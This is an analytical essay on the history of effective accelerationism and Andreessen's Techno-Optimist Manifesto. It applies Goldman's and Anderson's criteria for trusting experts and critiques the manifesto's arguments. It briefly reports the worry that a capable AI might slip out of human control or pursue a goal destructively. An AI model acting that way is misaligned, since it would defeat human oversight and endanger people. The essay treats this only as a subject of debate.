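# Epistemic conduct of accelerationist and techno-optimist movements

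## What effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto are

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc" (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose members want artificial intelligence and markets to develop as fast as possible. It began in 2022 among a few pseudonymous users of Twitter (now X) and reached a much larger public in 2023, when well-known investors took up the label. The most prominent of them was Marc Andreessen, who co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and later co-founded the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. On 16 October 2023 the firm published Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay in praise of technology, growth and free markets. The manifesto overlaps with e/acc but has a different author and history, although many readers took it for the movement's own statement.

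### How e/acc began

Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) describes late-night conversations early in the Covid pandemic between a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos (a play on the name of Amazon's founder) and a handful of other users. They talked on Twitter Spaces, the site's voice-chat feature. Many of them worked at large technology companies, found their employers unambitious, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Jezos later recalled wanting an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes".

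In May 2022 four accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter that is the earliest known text about e/acc. Jezos introduced the idea on Twitter the same month, in an announcement he has admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", or half-joking post. On 10 July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord published the more earnest *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that derives the case for acceleration from thermodynamics. They refer readers to an earlier "original post by Swarthy", so Jezos, though the most vocal founder, did not invent e/acc alone.

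The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists had come to see advanced AI as a threat to human survival and wanted companies to build it cautiously. In their notes, Jezos and bayeslord opposed the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine as capable as a person at most mental work. They also dismissed the altruists' charitable giving. Mother Jones quotes Jezos calling gifts to charity "a waste" because, he argued, a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. He recommended investing in startups instead.

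The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, mainly from the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of faculty and students at the University of Warwick. He thought capitalism had its own momentum, was remaking society, and would eventually produce machines that surpass and eliminate humanity. He thought people should intensify this process instead of restraining it. Jezos and bayeslord adopted two of these ideas. One is that capitalism is a form of intelligence, which they credit to Land in a footnote. The other is the end point they call the "technocapital singularity", where technology and markets feed each other's growth without limit.

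Jezos and bayeslord differ from Land mostly in mood. Land's writing dwells on the disintegration of the human species, while they look forward to larger and smarter civilizations spreading into space. But they do not break with him completely, since they also write in their notes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they do not much mind whether future minds run on cells or chips.

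During 2023 the label spread to people with money and large audiences. Andreessen added "e/acc" to a public profile, as did Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Asparouhova writes that the movement also caught the attention of the co-founders of two software companies, Notion and Intercom, and describes the label as a sign of solidarity. It is unclear what else the label committed anyone to. E/acc had no membership roll or agreed program, and by September 2023 there was a joke, reprinted by Studio Dirt, about challenging people to name ten "e/acc forks", or splinter versions. Asparouhova thinks the movement was clearer about what it opposed than about what it supported.

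Effective accelerationism did not oppose all AI safety work. Both Jezos and bayeslord said repeatedly that they supported alignment, which is research that aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and welfare. Bayeslord called it "valuable work" and complained about tweets that claimed otherwise. Jezos and bayeslord objected to slowing AI development out of fear.

### Andreessen's two texts of 2023

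Andreessen wrote about AI at length twice that year, first in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 6 June. In it, Andreessen responds to five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four but accepts the fifth, which he proposes to address through existing criminal law and AI built for defense. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will come to dominate the technology, and he concludes that AI companies large and small should build "as fast and aggressively as they can". The essay does not mention e/acc, but its practical advice is what e/acc's founders had been asking for.

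The manifesto followed in October. Fortune (2023) put its length at 5,000 words and described it as a sequel that took the themes of the June essay "to new extremes". It is broader than the essay, covering energy, prices, population and the virtues of markets as well as AI, and this time Andreessen acknowledges his debts to accelerationism. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes "We believe in accelerationism" and defines the term as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine". The closing list of "patron saints" starts with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord and also includes Ada Lovelace, Adam Smith and Land. The text does not, however, use the name "effective accelerationism".

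Andreessen openly sympathized with e/acc but wrote his own manifesto. E/acc's founders did not sign it, and a16z's standard footer attributes such posts to the individual writer, not the firm. Journalists have often blurred the distinction between the manifesto and the movement. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, accurately counts Andreessen among the powerful figures who embraced e/acc. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) says he used the manifesto to proclaim himself the movement's "de facto spokesman", but he made no such proclamation in it.

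If Andreessen misstates a fact in the manifesto, bayeslord, who did not write it, is not to blame. But Andreessen bears some responsibility for the quality of the patron saints' work, because he offers it as support for his claims when he recommends reading them "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations".

### Where the movement and its founder stand in late 2026

In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos, who had launched e/acc partly as a joke, was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) describes him as a co-founder of Extropic, which designs chips that compute with the natural randomness of very low-power electronics. On 30 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to scale up the technology and bring it onshore. Five weeks later the company introduced Extropic's *Z1T*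 (2026), a family of models for its new Z1 chip that resemble the transformers behind today's chatbots, with over a hundred times the energy efficiency of graphics processors.

The movement has also moved closer to politics. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the technology investor Mark Pincus invoked effective accelerationism by name, and other technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation. In May 2026, RealClearBooks wrote that e/acc had a following among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right, and that it favored deregulating the tech industry, including AI and nuclear power. In an informal Twitter poll from the early period, cited by Asparouhova, adherents split about evenly between left and right. The movement may have shifted rightward since then, but a Twitter poll and a magazine's passing description are weak evidence for a trend.

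### Four positions that people run together

Arguments about e/acc go wrong quickly when "accelerationist", "e/acc", "techno-optimist" and "AI skeptic" serve as synonyms.

Accelerationism is the oldest and widest of the four. Accelerationists hold that people should intensify the technological and economic forces of capitalism in order to transform society, and they disagree sharply about what should come out at the other end. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who wrote in the 2010s, are accelerationists of the left. They want to use automation and the rest of capitalism's machinery to get beyond capitalism, an aim that puts them at odds with both e/acc and Andreessen. (Some far-right extremists use the same word for violence meant to hasten social collapse. That is a separate usage.)

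E/acc is a movement that began in 2022. Its members call themselves accelerationists and are nearly always techno-optimists, but they can hold these views without doubting AI risk on technical grounds. Jezos, for example, identifies as a post-humanist in the 2022 notes and expects that intelligence will have to move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars. Someone who thinks machines may succeed humanity, and welcomes it, has not given a technical reason to believe that humans will stay in charge. Much of the disagreement between Jezos and people who fear AI is over how bad that succession would be.

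Techno-optimism is the view that technology is the main source of human progress and on balance good. Noah Smith, an economics writer, holds this view without sharing e/acc's faith in free markets. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he distinguishes the belief that much useful technology remains to be discovered from the belief that new technology will make the world better. He accepts both with reservations, and thinks each depends on choosing the right policies. Smith endorsed Andreessen's manifesto in general terms but removed statism, bureaucracy and monopolies from its list of enemies, arguing that government programs helped produce the internet and the Covid vaccines, and that monopolists' laboratories produced the transistor and generative AI. He also considers sustainability one of technology's goals, whereas Andreessen had listed it as one of the names used by a "demoralization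 campaign".

A technical skeptic is an AI researcher who gives technical reasons for thinking that an AI catastrophe such as human extinction is unlikely. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that side in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. She has spent much of her career warning that people overrate AI systems, so she fits poorly in a movement that wants to speed up their development. Someone can hold her position without having any view about deregulation or the destiny of civilization.

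Andreessen and Mitchell can both say that AI is not going to wipe us out, so their views are easy to confuse. A reader who hears only that sentence can't tell which kind of thinking led to it. The opposing camp, called risk proponents here, argues that advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe. Its members also disagree with each other about how likely that is and what to do about it.

### Judging conduct and judging truth

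Epistemic conduct is the way a person forms, defends, shares and corrects claims. It includes whether someone checks a statistic before repeating it, describes an opponent's view fairly, answers objections, and admits mistakes. Good conduct does not guarantee that a claim is true, and people can also reach true claims carelessly, by luck or by repeating what someone more careful worked out.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, annotated Andreessen's June essay with mostly scathing comments. Beside the section on whether AI will kill everyone, he objects that Andreessen promised to weigh the arguments on their merits and then called his opponents a cult. In the same note, Jacobs says that he too sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills us all, so he shares Andreessen's conclusion but rejects his defense of it.

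Jacobs is a little too harsh here. The section does argue that AI cannot want to kill anyone, because it is not alive and has no evolved drives. Andreessen does not address the standard reply from people who warn about AI risk, which is that a system can pursue a goal destructively without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense. He fairly asks what observation would falsify their fears, but then turns to their motives. These criticisms of his reasoning do not establish whether AI will kill anyone.

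In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses Andreessen of citing 56 allies and nobody who disagrees, and of lacking respect for data. If these charges about his conduct are fair, they are reasons to stop relying on Andreessen's word, but the manifesto's claims still need to be checked some other way.

Relying less on a speaker is different from believing the opposite of what he says. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and then hears a confident assurance that there will be none. If the speaker would have given that assurance whether or not a catastrophe was coming, it carries no information, and the reader should stay at 10 percent. Dropping to 5 percent would assume the speaker has knowledge he has not shown. Rising to 20 percent because he was rude or sloppy would also be a mistake, since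 his conduct does not affect how dangerous AI is.

Conduct therefore matters most to people who have to take someone's word, which on AI risk is nearly everyone. Do e/acc and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto defend their claims in a way that earns a reader's trust? If not, should that reader also trust technical skeptics less because they reach a similar conclusion about catastrophe, or judge each of those researchers separately?

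## How a non-expert can judge whom to trust

People who have to take someone's word on AI risk get conflicting answers from people trained to assess the technical arguments. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the "novice/2-expert" problem. A novice has to decide which of two apparent experts to believe more, but has no opinion on the subject that he trusts enough to test them against. He also lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to decide.

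Another philosopher, John Hardwig, thought that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind, because the layperson does not share the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that someone can lack those reasons and still have grounds for thinking they are good. Similarly, jurors who did not see a crime can find out whether an eyewitness was at the scene and how well he sees.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

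Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge between rival experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the rivals, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

Judging experts by their arguments is harder than it looks. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' subject and the novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if it lies outside that subject and the novice may be able to check it. For most readers, a claim about what goals a neural network will acquire in training is esoteric. An example of an exoteric claim is that Andreessen's manifesto offers a reading list in place of citations. Experts argue largely from esoteric premises, and the novice usually can't tell how well those premises support the conclusion either.

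A non-expert can still watch how experts argue with each other. If one expert answers every piece of evidence her rival brings up, while the rival never answers hers, she has what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. He treats it as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too.

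A non-expert can also ask what others in the field think, but Goldman warns that their agreement adds little evidence unless their views are at least partly independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more about the subject by polling them.

Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. An expert's opinion should move the novice according to a ratio: how likely the expert is to hold that opinion if it is true, divided by how likely she is to hold it if it is false. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the novice starts at even odds on some claim, and expert X would endorse it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. X's endorsement has a ratio of 4, which takes the novice to odds of 4 to 1, or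 80 percent. Then expert Y agrees with X. The ratio for Y's agreement is:

P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X endorses the claim and it is false)

For a follower who always agrees with X, this ratio is 1 ÷ 1, and the novice should stay at 80 percent. The same goes for someone who agrees with X nine times out of ten whether or not X is right, because 0.9 ÷ 0.9 is also 1. But if Y checks X's reasoning and would agree 90 percent of the time when X is right and only 45 percent of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is 2, and the novice can move to odds of 8 to 1, about 89 percent. Y's agreement is evidence even if she learned a great deal from X, as long as she is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

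A thousand accounts that repost the same thread add almost no evidence that it is true, unless their owners would have been less likely to repost it if it were false. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. The principle might fail because followers choose their guru, and if they tend to choose reliable ones, their allegiance is some evidence that this one is reliable. Goldman's formula can account for that case, though, because such followers are not quite blind and are more likely to agree with a guru who is right.

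Credentials and other third-party appraisals have similar problems. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, because a university grants it to people who have mastered the methods and facts its experts consider fundamental. If a whole discipline shares a bias, its credentials will not reveal it.

Evidence of an expert's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofits had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows only that one of two rival experts has money at stake is justified in trusting the other more.

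Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. A statement that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can infer that she has some special knowledge, even if they don't understand her methods.

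On AI risk, a track record is the evidence people would most like to have, but it is mostly unavailable. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year can be checked soon enough. But a researcher can be right about capabilities and wrong about catastrophe, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

### Anderson's marks of trustworthiness

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She worries that citizens in a democracy have a say over policies that rest on science they can't evaluate, but she thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge the scientists instead. She proposes asking whether a speaker is in a position to know, honestly reports what he believes, and answers to other people with relevant expertise.

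To judge expertise, Anderson offers a ladder. From the bottom up, it runs:

1. laypeople;
2. people with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science;
3. scientists with a doctorate in some other field;
4. scientists from another field whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics;
5. scientists with a doctorate in the field itself;
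6. scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field;
7. scientists whose current findings other experts widely recognize and build on;
8. leaders of the field, who have advanced theories or methods that became standard, and who often hold its major prizes.

The higher someone ranks, the more weight their testimony deserves, with especially steep increases across the top three levels. A layperson can usually work out a speaker's level by looking up their biography and publications.

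Anderson then gives four signs that should make a reader doubt someone's honesty. The first is a conflict of interest, such as taking money from people who benefit if the public believes a particular claim. (An investor who argues against regulating the companies he invests in has such a conflict, whether or not his argument is sound.) The second is past scientific dishonesty, including plagiarism, faking data, and repeatedly citing research that does not support what one says. The third is making misleading statements, for example by cherry-picking data or quoting out of context. The last is persistently misrepresenting opponents' arguments or falsely accusing them of dishonesty.

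Four further signs concern what Anderson calls epistemic responsibility, a willingness to answer to other inquirers. The first is evading peer review, which people do when they refuse without good reason to share their data, hide their methods, do not submit their work to journals, or take their ideas to the press and politicians before making the case to experts. The second is dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it and never responding to the refutation. The third is advancing crackpot theories in other fields, such as that HIV does not cause AIDS. The fourth is voluntarily associating with crackpots, by publishing their work or sending work to them. Merely agreeing with a crackpot about something is not one of the signs, which matters for the technical skeptics. Because a layperson may not recognize every crackpot theory, Anderson would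 count only those that the public generally knows to be baseless.

Dialogic irrationality is the least familiar of these signs, and she illustrates it with an imaginary exchange. A man who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist answers with a line of fossils that runs from a four-legged hoofed animal, *Sinonyx*, through *Pakicetus*, *Ambulocetus*, *Rodhocetus*, *Basilosaurus* and *Dorudon* to modern toothed whales. Along the way the hind limbs gradually disappear, and the nostrils move from the front of the head to the top, where they form a blowhole. The denier repeats his claim without addressing this evidence.

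A reader who has never heard of *Ambulocetus* can see what is wrong here. The denier made a general claim, the paleontologist offered a counterexample, and the denier's next remark has nothing to do with whales. The reader needs to know what would count as an answer, but not whether the paleontologist is right about the bones. In Anderson's alternative ending, the denier says that *Ambulocetus* and *Rodhocetus* can't be ancestors of whales because they were reptiles. He is wrong about the animals, but his reply addresses the counterexample, so nobody could accuse him of dialogic irrationality.

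This test is lenient, since any reply passes, even a terrible one. Anderson also limits it to cases where one can verify that the two sides engaged with each other, because scientists can't be expected to notice every theory that somebody posts. An accuser has to check that the claim and the refutation are both public, that the speaker repeated the claim after the refutation, and that the speaker hasn't replied somewhere else.

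Anderson tests her criteria on climate change, using little more than Wikipedia. She finds a survey there in which 97 percent of climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. The Oregon Petition, which skeptics could cite in response, claimed 31,072 signers as of 2008, but only 3,697 of them claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. Scientific American randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign.

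She also follows the dispute over the "hockey stick", a reconstruction of a thousand years of Northern Hemisphere temperatures that showed a steep recent rise. Critics attacked it in 2003. The National Academy of Sciences investigated, found errors, and confirmed the substance of the result, and one of the original scientists published corrected work with better data. Many critics ignored this and went on alleging fraud in the 1998 paper, doing in a real dispute what the denier does in the whale exchange. The scientists' side had shown good epistemic conduct by admitting and fixing its errors.

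### Can novices really use the marks?

People who already hold a mistaken view most need the marks of a trustworthy expert, but are likely to be the worst at applying them, because they often lack the background knowledge and have a motive for finding fault with anyone who contradicts them. Anderson herself reports evidence of this from Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author said that global warming posed a high risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy expert, compared with 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When an author with the same credentials said the risk was low, 51 percent of the first group and 86 percent of the second agreed that he was.

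Anderson thinks people can use the marks but often aren't disposed to. She blames misleading media, the separation of people with different politics, and the influence of values that Kahan measured, and she would try to reform public discussion. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses a different remedy from the philosopher Johnny Brennan, who wants people to examine how they assess experts. This could help a little, because a reader who admires builders and dislikes regulators, or the reverse, can ask whether he would have accepted the same credentials from someone who said the opposite. But someone whose values are distorting his judgment may also misjudge how fair he is being.

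Applying the marks also takes information that people may not have. In 2015 Ghana's parliament suspended trials of two Ebola vaccines that the country's Food and Drugs Authority had approved. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of renowned professors, had objected that one of the trials was unsafe and raised concerns about including children. A Ghanaian who tried to use Anderson's ladder would have struggled, because it ranks individuals. This dispute was between two institutions, and it was hard to tell which scientists stood behind either statement. The authority was officially responsible for regulating trials, but agencies don't always do their jobs well, and the academy also had members who knew about trials. Little of the relevant information was online. Most people followed the dispute through newspapers, radio and television, amid rumors that the trials would spread Ebola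 in a country with no recorded cases. Parliament approved the trials five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

Some of this was avoidable. The two bodies could have named their experts and disclosed their interests, and reporters could have pressed them to. Anderson also assumes that people have access to the web, so a case where many did not is hardly a refutation of her. Still, a clash between two respectable institutions would have been difficult for laypeople anywhere. The argument over AI has mostly taken place on the web, between people who sign their names, which makes it easier to investigate. (E/acc's founders, who used pseudonyms, are an exception.)

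Levy agrees that Goldman and Anderson picked sensible criteria, and he thinks people already use something like them. His more fundamental objection is that using them well in a persistent dispute requires expertise that the novice lacks.

A novice is supposed to check that experts are independent and discount those who merely echo each other, but scientists have to rely on one another all the time. A biologist accepts findings she could not replicate and ignores research programs that her colleagues have abandoned. The right amount of deference varies by field, so only an insider can tell when it has become groupthink, which is what climate contrarians allege. Experts' interests are also hard for a novice to weigh. Climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige, and a novice who is seriously in doubt can't readily tell why that should corrupt them less than oil money corrupts their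 opponents. Dialectical superiority can mislead too, because a well-prepared industry advocate may outshine a real expert who debates badly.

Even using the ladder takes judgment. William Happer, a physicist, denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan classed him as an epistemic trespasser, an expert who rules on questions outside his own field, and wondered how a novice was supposed to know that. Levy replies that it is harder than Brennan realized, because climate science draws on physics. AI risk has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. A leading machine-learning researcher is on the top rung for questions about how current systems work, but it is far less clear whether she is also there for questions about what much more capable systems would do and how companies and governments would respond.

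Levy concludes that novices who pick a side by these criteria are committing their own version of trespassing. He says that in practice the criteria let people extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts a university comes to trust its professors, and then the people those professors vouch for. Someone who starts by trusting unreliable institutions can be just as careful and end up believing the wrong people. Levy would rather improve the information environment, for example by giving more reliable news sources a wider reach, than teach individuals to check credentials.

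He is persuasive about disputes in which both sides have credentialed and articulate spokesmen, where the marks may well leave a novice unable to reach a verdict. But he concedes that dialectical superiority can separate people who know the issue, or at least argue skillfully, from those who do neither, so the marks can still help a novice rule out the latter. Most of us can't judge which of two competent researchers understands neural networks better, but we can notice that an essayist has attributed to his opponents something they never said by comparing his text with theirs. This still requires a little trust, since the reader has to believe that the quotations are genuine.

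Novices can also be too quick to see misconduct. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, discusses an example from two critics, Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield, in which a doomsday cult leader prophesies that the world will end on a certain date and invents an excuse when it doesn't. Simpson and Handfield think his followers should notice this and stop deferring to him. Levy agrees that people should not defer uncritically, but he rejects the general rule of heavily discounting anyone who seems to be making excuses after the fact. Climate skeptics apply that rule when they say that scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because cold snaps had embarrassed them. Levy thinks a novice who believes he has caught an expert in an error should be very slow to conclude that the expert is the one who is mistaken, and should never do so without help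 from others with expertise.

That is good advice for anyone criticizing e/acc or its opponents. It is easy to accuse almost any group that talks about the future of moving the goalposts or being a cult. A charge that someone ignored a particular published objection is much easier to check.

### When the experts have not agreed

Anderson also wants laypeople to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, by looking at reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, and statements from leading scientific bodies. She says laypeople should suspend judgment until a consensus exists, then accept it even if a few scientists dissent or a few of its supporters have behaved badly.

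There is an expert consensus on climate change, but not on whether advanced AI threatens human survival. Surveys of AI researchers find a wide range of opinion, and some of the field's most eminent figures directly contradict each other. So a layperson who follows Anderson's advice will not accept that AI is going to kill everyone, or that it won't, just because a famous scientist says so.

People who suspend judgment in this way can still take the risk seriously. Someone unsure whether a bridge is sound has a good reason to keep heavy trucks off it while engineers argue, though he might also decide that the risk doesn't justify the detour. How much risk to accept in return for faster progress is partly a value judgment, and Anderson notes that scientists have no special expertise in those. Citizens can take part in that decision without first working out which computer scientist is right.

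Goldman is slightly less restrictive. He asks when a novice may give one expert more credence than another, which falls short of accepting her view outright, and he thinks evidence about bias or past success can sometimes justify this. On AI risk, such evidence might justify favoring one side, but probably only slightly, because track records are thin and people on both sides have interests that could bias them. Levy would doubt even that. If a dispute is honest and the specialists can't resolve it, he sees little hope that outsiders will.

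The marks can still help a reader decide whose disagreement counts. The Oregon Petition made climate scientists look divided by adding thousands of people who were not climate scientists. If most of the confident people on one side of the AI debate stood low on the ladder and didn't answer objections, a reader should leave those people out before asking how divided the experts are. If the remaining researchers still disagree, the reader is back to suspending judgment.

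## The manifesto as assertion without argument

Andreessen published the manifesto under his own name on his firm's website. It runs to about 5,200 words in 15 parts, with titles such as "Lies", "Truth", "Markets" and "The Enemy", and most of its paragraphs are one or two sentences long. The election forecaster Nate Silver counted roughly 108 statements. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, counted 113 uses of "We believe", about one every 46 words. He called the text a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress", after the statement of faith that many Christians recite in church.

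Andreessen begins with "We are being lied to" and then says "we are told" that technology takes our jobs, ruins the environment and threatens our future. He doesn't say who told us, and he never quotes a living critic. One writer in Fortune (2023) found the manifesto "less notable for its substance than for its style" and compared it to Milton's blank verse. Another Fortune (2023) article contrasted the manifesto's opening with a talk in which Andrew Ng, a cofounder of the Google Brain research team, told people who want to stop AI, "You're wrong". The article complained that Andreessen's kind of optimism leaves no room for doubt or debate. Ng offers little argument either, but he at least treats his critics as mistaken, which leaves open the possibility of persuading them.

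### What Andreessen offers in support

Nine of the manifesto's claims show how much the support varies.

| Claim | What Andreessen offers |
|---|---|
| The creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value | Evidence: a finding by the economist William Nordhaus |
| Americans emit less carbon per person than they did 100 years ago | Evidence: a fact that anyone can check, though he gives no source |
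| More technology can solve any material problem | Evidence: six past successes, such as vaccines and electric light |
| In a free market, comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology | A source: the economist David Ricardo |
| Job growth can continue forever | A source: Milton Friedman's remark that human wants are infinite |
| Technological advances speed up further advances | A source: the futurist Ray Kurzweil |
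| The world's population could easily reach 50 billion | Neither |
| The precautionary principle began as a way to stop nuclear power | Neither |
| People will always be the masters of technology | Neither |

Even the claims with evidence have problems. Nordhaus estimated that American businesses had kept only about 2 percent of the gains from innovation since 1948. Andreessen infers from this that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", and ends the paragraph with "QED". But the estimate is an average over a whole economy, and it doesn't subtract harm to bystanders, such as pollution. The dispute is about AI, and the estimate doesn't show whether any particular technology will do more good than harm.

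Andreessen is right that American carbon emissions per person are lower than a century ago, but the population has roughly tripled since then, so total emissions are much higher. He adds that emissions per person fell "even without nuclear power", although reactors generate nearly a fifth of American electricity. He may mean without the 1,000 plants that President Nixon called for, a plan he mentions earlier. The six successes are open to an objection that Alan Jacobs had already made in his notes on Andreessen's June essay, that anything looks great if you list its successes and leave out its failures.

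When Andreessen relies on a famous name, he often claims more than the source established. Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains why two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it doesn't predict how well the weaker party will live. Under the theory, an accountant might still find work if a machine could do the job for a dollar an hour, but the pay could fall toward a dollar. Friedman's remark has a similar gap, because endless wants create endless jobs for people only if people rather than machines do the work of satisfying them.

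Andreessen does better on central planning. He credits Friedrich Hayek with the idea that it fails, and explains that planners at the center don't know what buyers want because that knowledge is scattered among the people closest to those buyers. The argument is brief, but a reader can disagree with a specific step.

Some unsupported claims are still easy to check. The precautionary principle is, roughly, the rule that people should not take an action that might cause serious harm until they know more about it. Andreessen presents it as an invention of the campaign against nuclear power. Scholars usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, particularly rules on air pollution.

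The last item in the table matters most for AI risk. People who warn about AI risk say that humans might lose control of a sufficiently capable machine. Andreessen says that we "will always be the masters of technology", and his only support nearby is a remark that a victim mentality is a curse. "Existential risk" appears once in the manifesto, in a list of names for what he calls a demoralization campaign.

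In *On the Edge* (2024), Silver says he agreed with 84 percent of the manifesto's statements, or about 91 of them. He thought the others were exaggerated, and he objects to accelerationism on the question of AI's risk to human survival. The score is a good reason not to dismiss the manifesto as nonsense, but it measures how many of the statements Silver believes, not how many Andreessen defended. It also gives each statement the same weight, though someone could agree with everything Andreessen writes about markets, electric light and courage, reject the single sentence about mastering technology, and end up opposed to him on AI.

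In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner advises readers of such essays to work out which parts are new and then ask whether those parts are true. This is a more useful test because much of what such authors say is correct, but scholars established it long ago. By that test, Andreessen deserves little credit for saying that vaccines and markets have done a lot of good, and most of the scrutiny should go to the claims where he goes further, such as those about AI.

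The list of patron saints is useless for checking the manifesto's claims, because Andreessen doesn't say which book supports which claim. At least two people on the list also wrote about the fear that Andreessen wants to talk readers out of, so Marcus wasn't quite right to call everyone on it an ally. In 1955, Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto with Albert Einstein warning that nuclear weapons could end the human race. That same year, the mathematician John von Neumann published an essay called "Can We Survive Technology?". He thought the danger was real but doubted that banning technologies would work.

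### "A form of murder"

The manifesto's most serious accusation is in the part on intelligence. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that the missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder". 404 Media took him to mean that impeding AI "in any way" is murder, which seems a fair reading. His argument needs four premises:

1. AI will prevent deaths that would otherwise happen.
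2. Slowing AI postpones this, so some people die who would have lived.
3. Someone who holds back a life-saving technology is responsible for the resulting deaths, much as a murderer is.
4. Slowing AI does not prevent as many deaths as it causes.

Andreessen more or less states the first three, and never mentions the fourth.

The first claim is plausible. Andreessen gives car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as examples of deaths AI could prevent, but no figures. People who warn about AI risk sometimes pass too quickly over the deaths that slowing AI could cause, and the point deserves an answer even from those who think he is wrong. Silver, for instance, discussed with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group for people who want to do good, whether it is selfish to slow AI down.

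Andreessen words the second premise too strongly. A law that delayed a new image generator for a year would slow AI down but probably wouldn't kill anyone. A law that held back the most capable general models might delay medical research, and how much would depend on the law.

The third premise is harder to accept. If a drug regulator insists on another year of trials and the drug turns out to work, people may die because of the delay, and others can reasonably call the decision a terrible mistake. Few would call it murder, because the regulator is trying to protect people from a drug that might kill them. Some philosophers think that letting someone die is as bad as killing them. But by that standard, a rich man who buys a second house instead of mosquito nets for malarial regions is also a kind of murderer, and Andreessen probably wouldn't agree. Someone who adopts this standard must also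 count the deaths that AI might cause, so the argument then depends on the fourth premise.

Some arithmetic shows what the fourth premise requires. Suppose that delaying AI by a year forgoes one million lives that it would have saved. (About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so this is roughly what would happen if AI could prevent most of those deaths.) Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. On average, the delay saves as many lives as it costs when:

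reduction in the chance of catastrophe × 8,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

The break-even reduction is 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. That is close to an American's annual chance of dying in a road accident, a risk people wear seat belts to reduce.

The figure of one million is only an illustration, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If ten million people die during the year's delay whom AI would have saved, the delay breaks even by lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.125 percentage points. If AI would have saved all of the about 60 million people who die each year from any cause, the break-even figure is 0.75 percentage points. This calculation excludes everyone who might be born later, and including them would make extinction look even worse.

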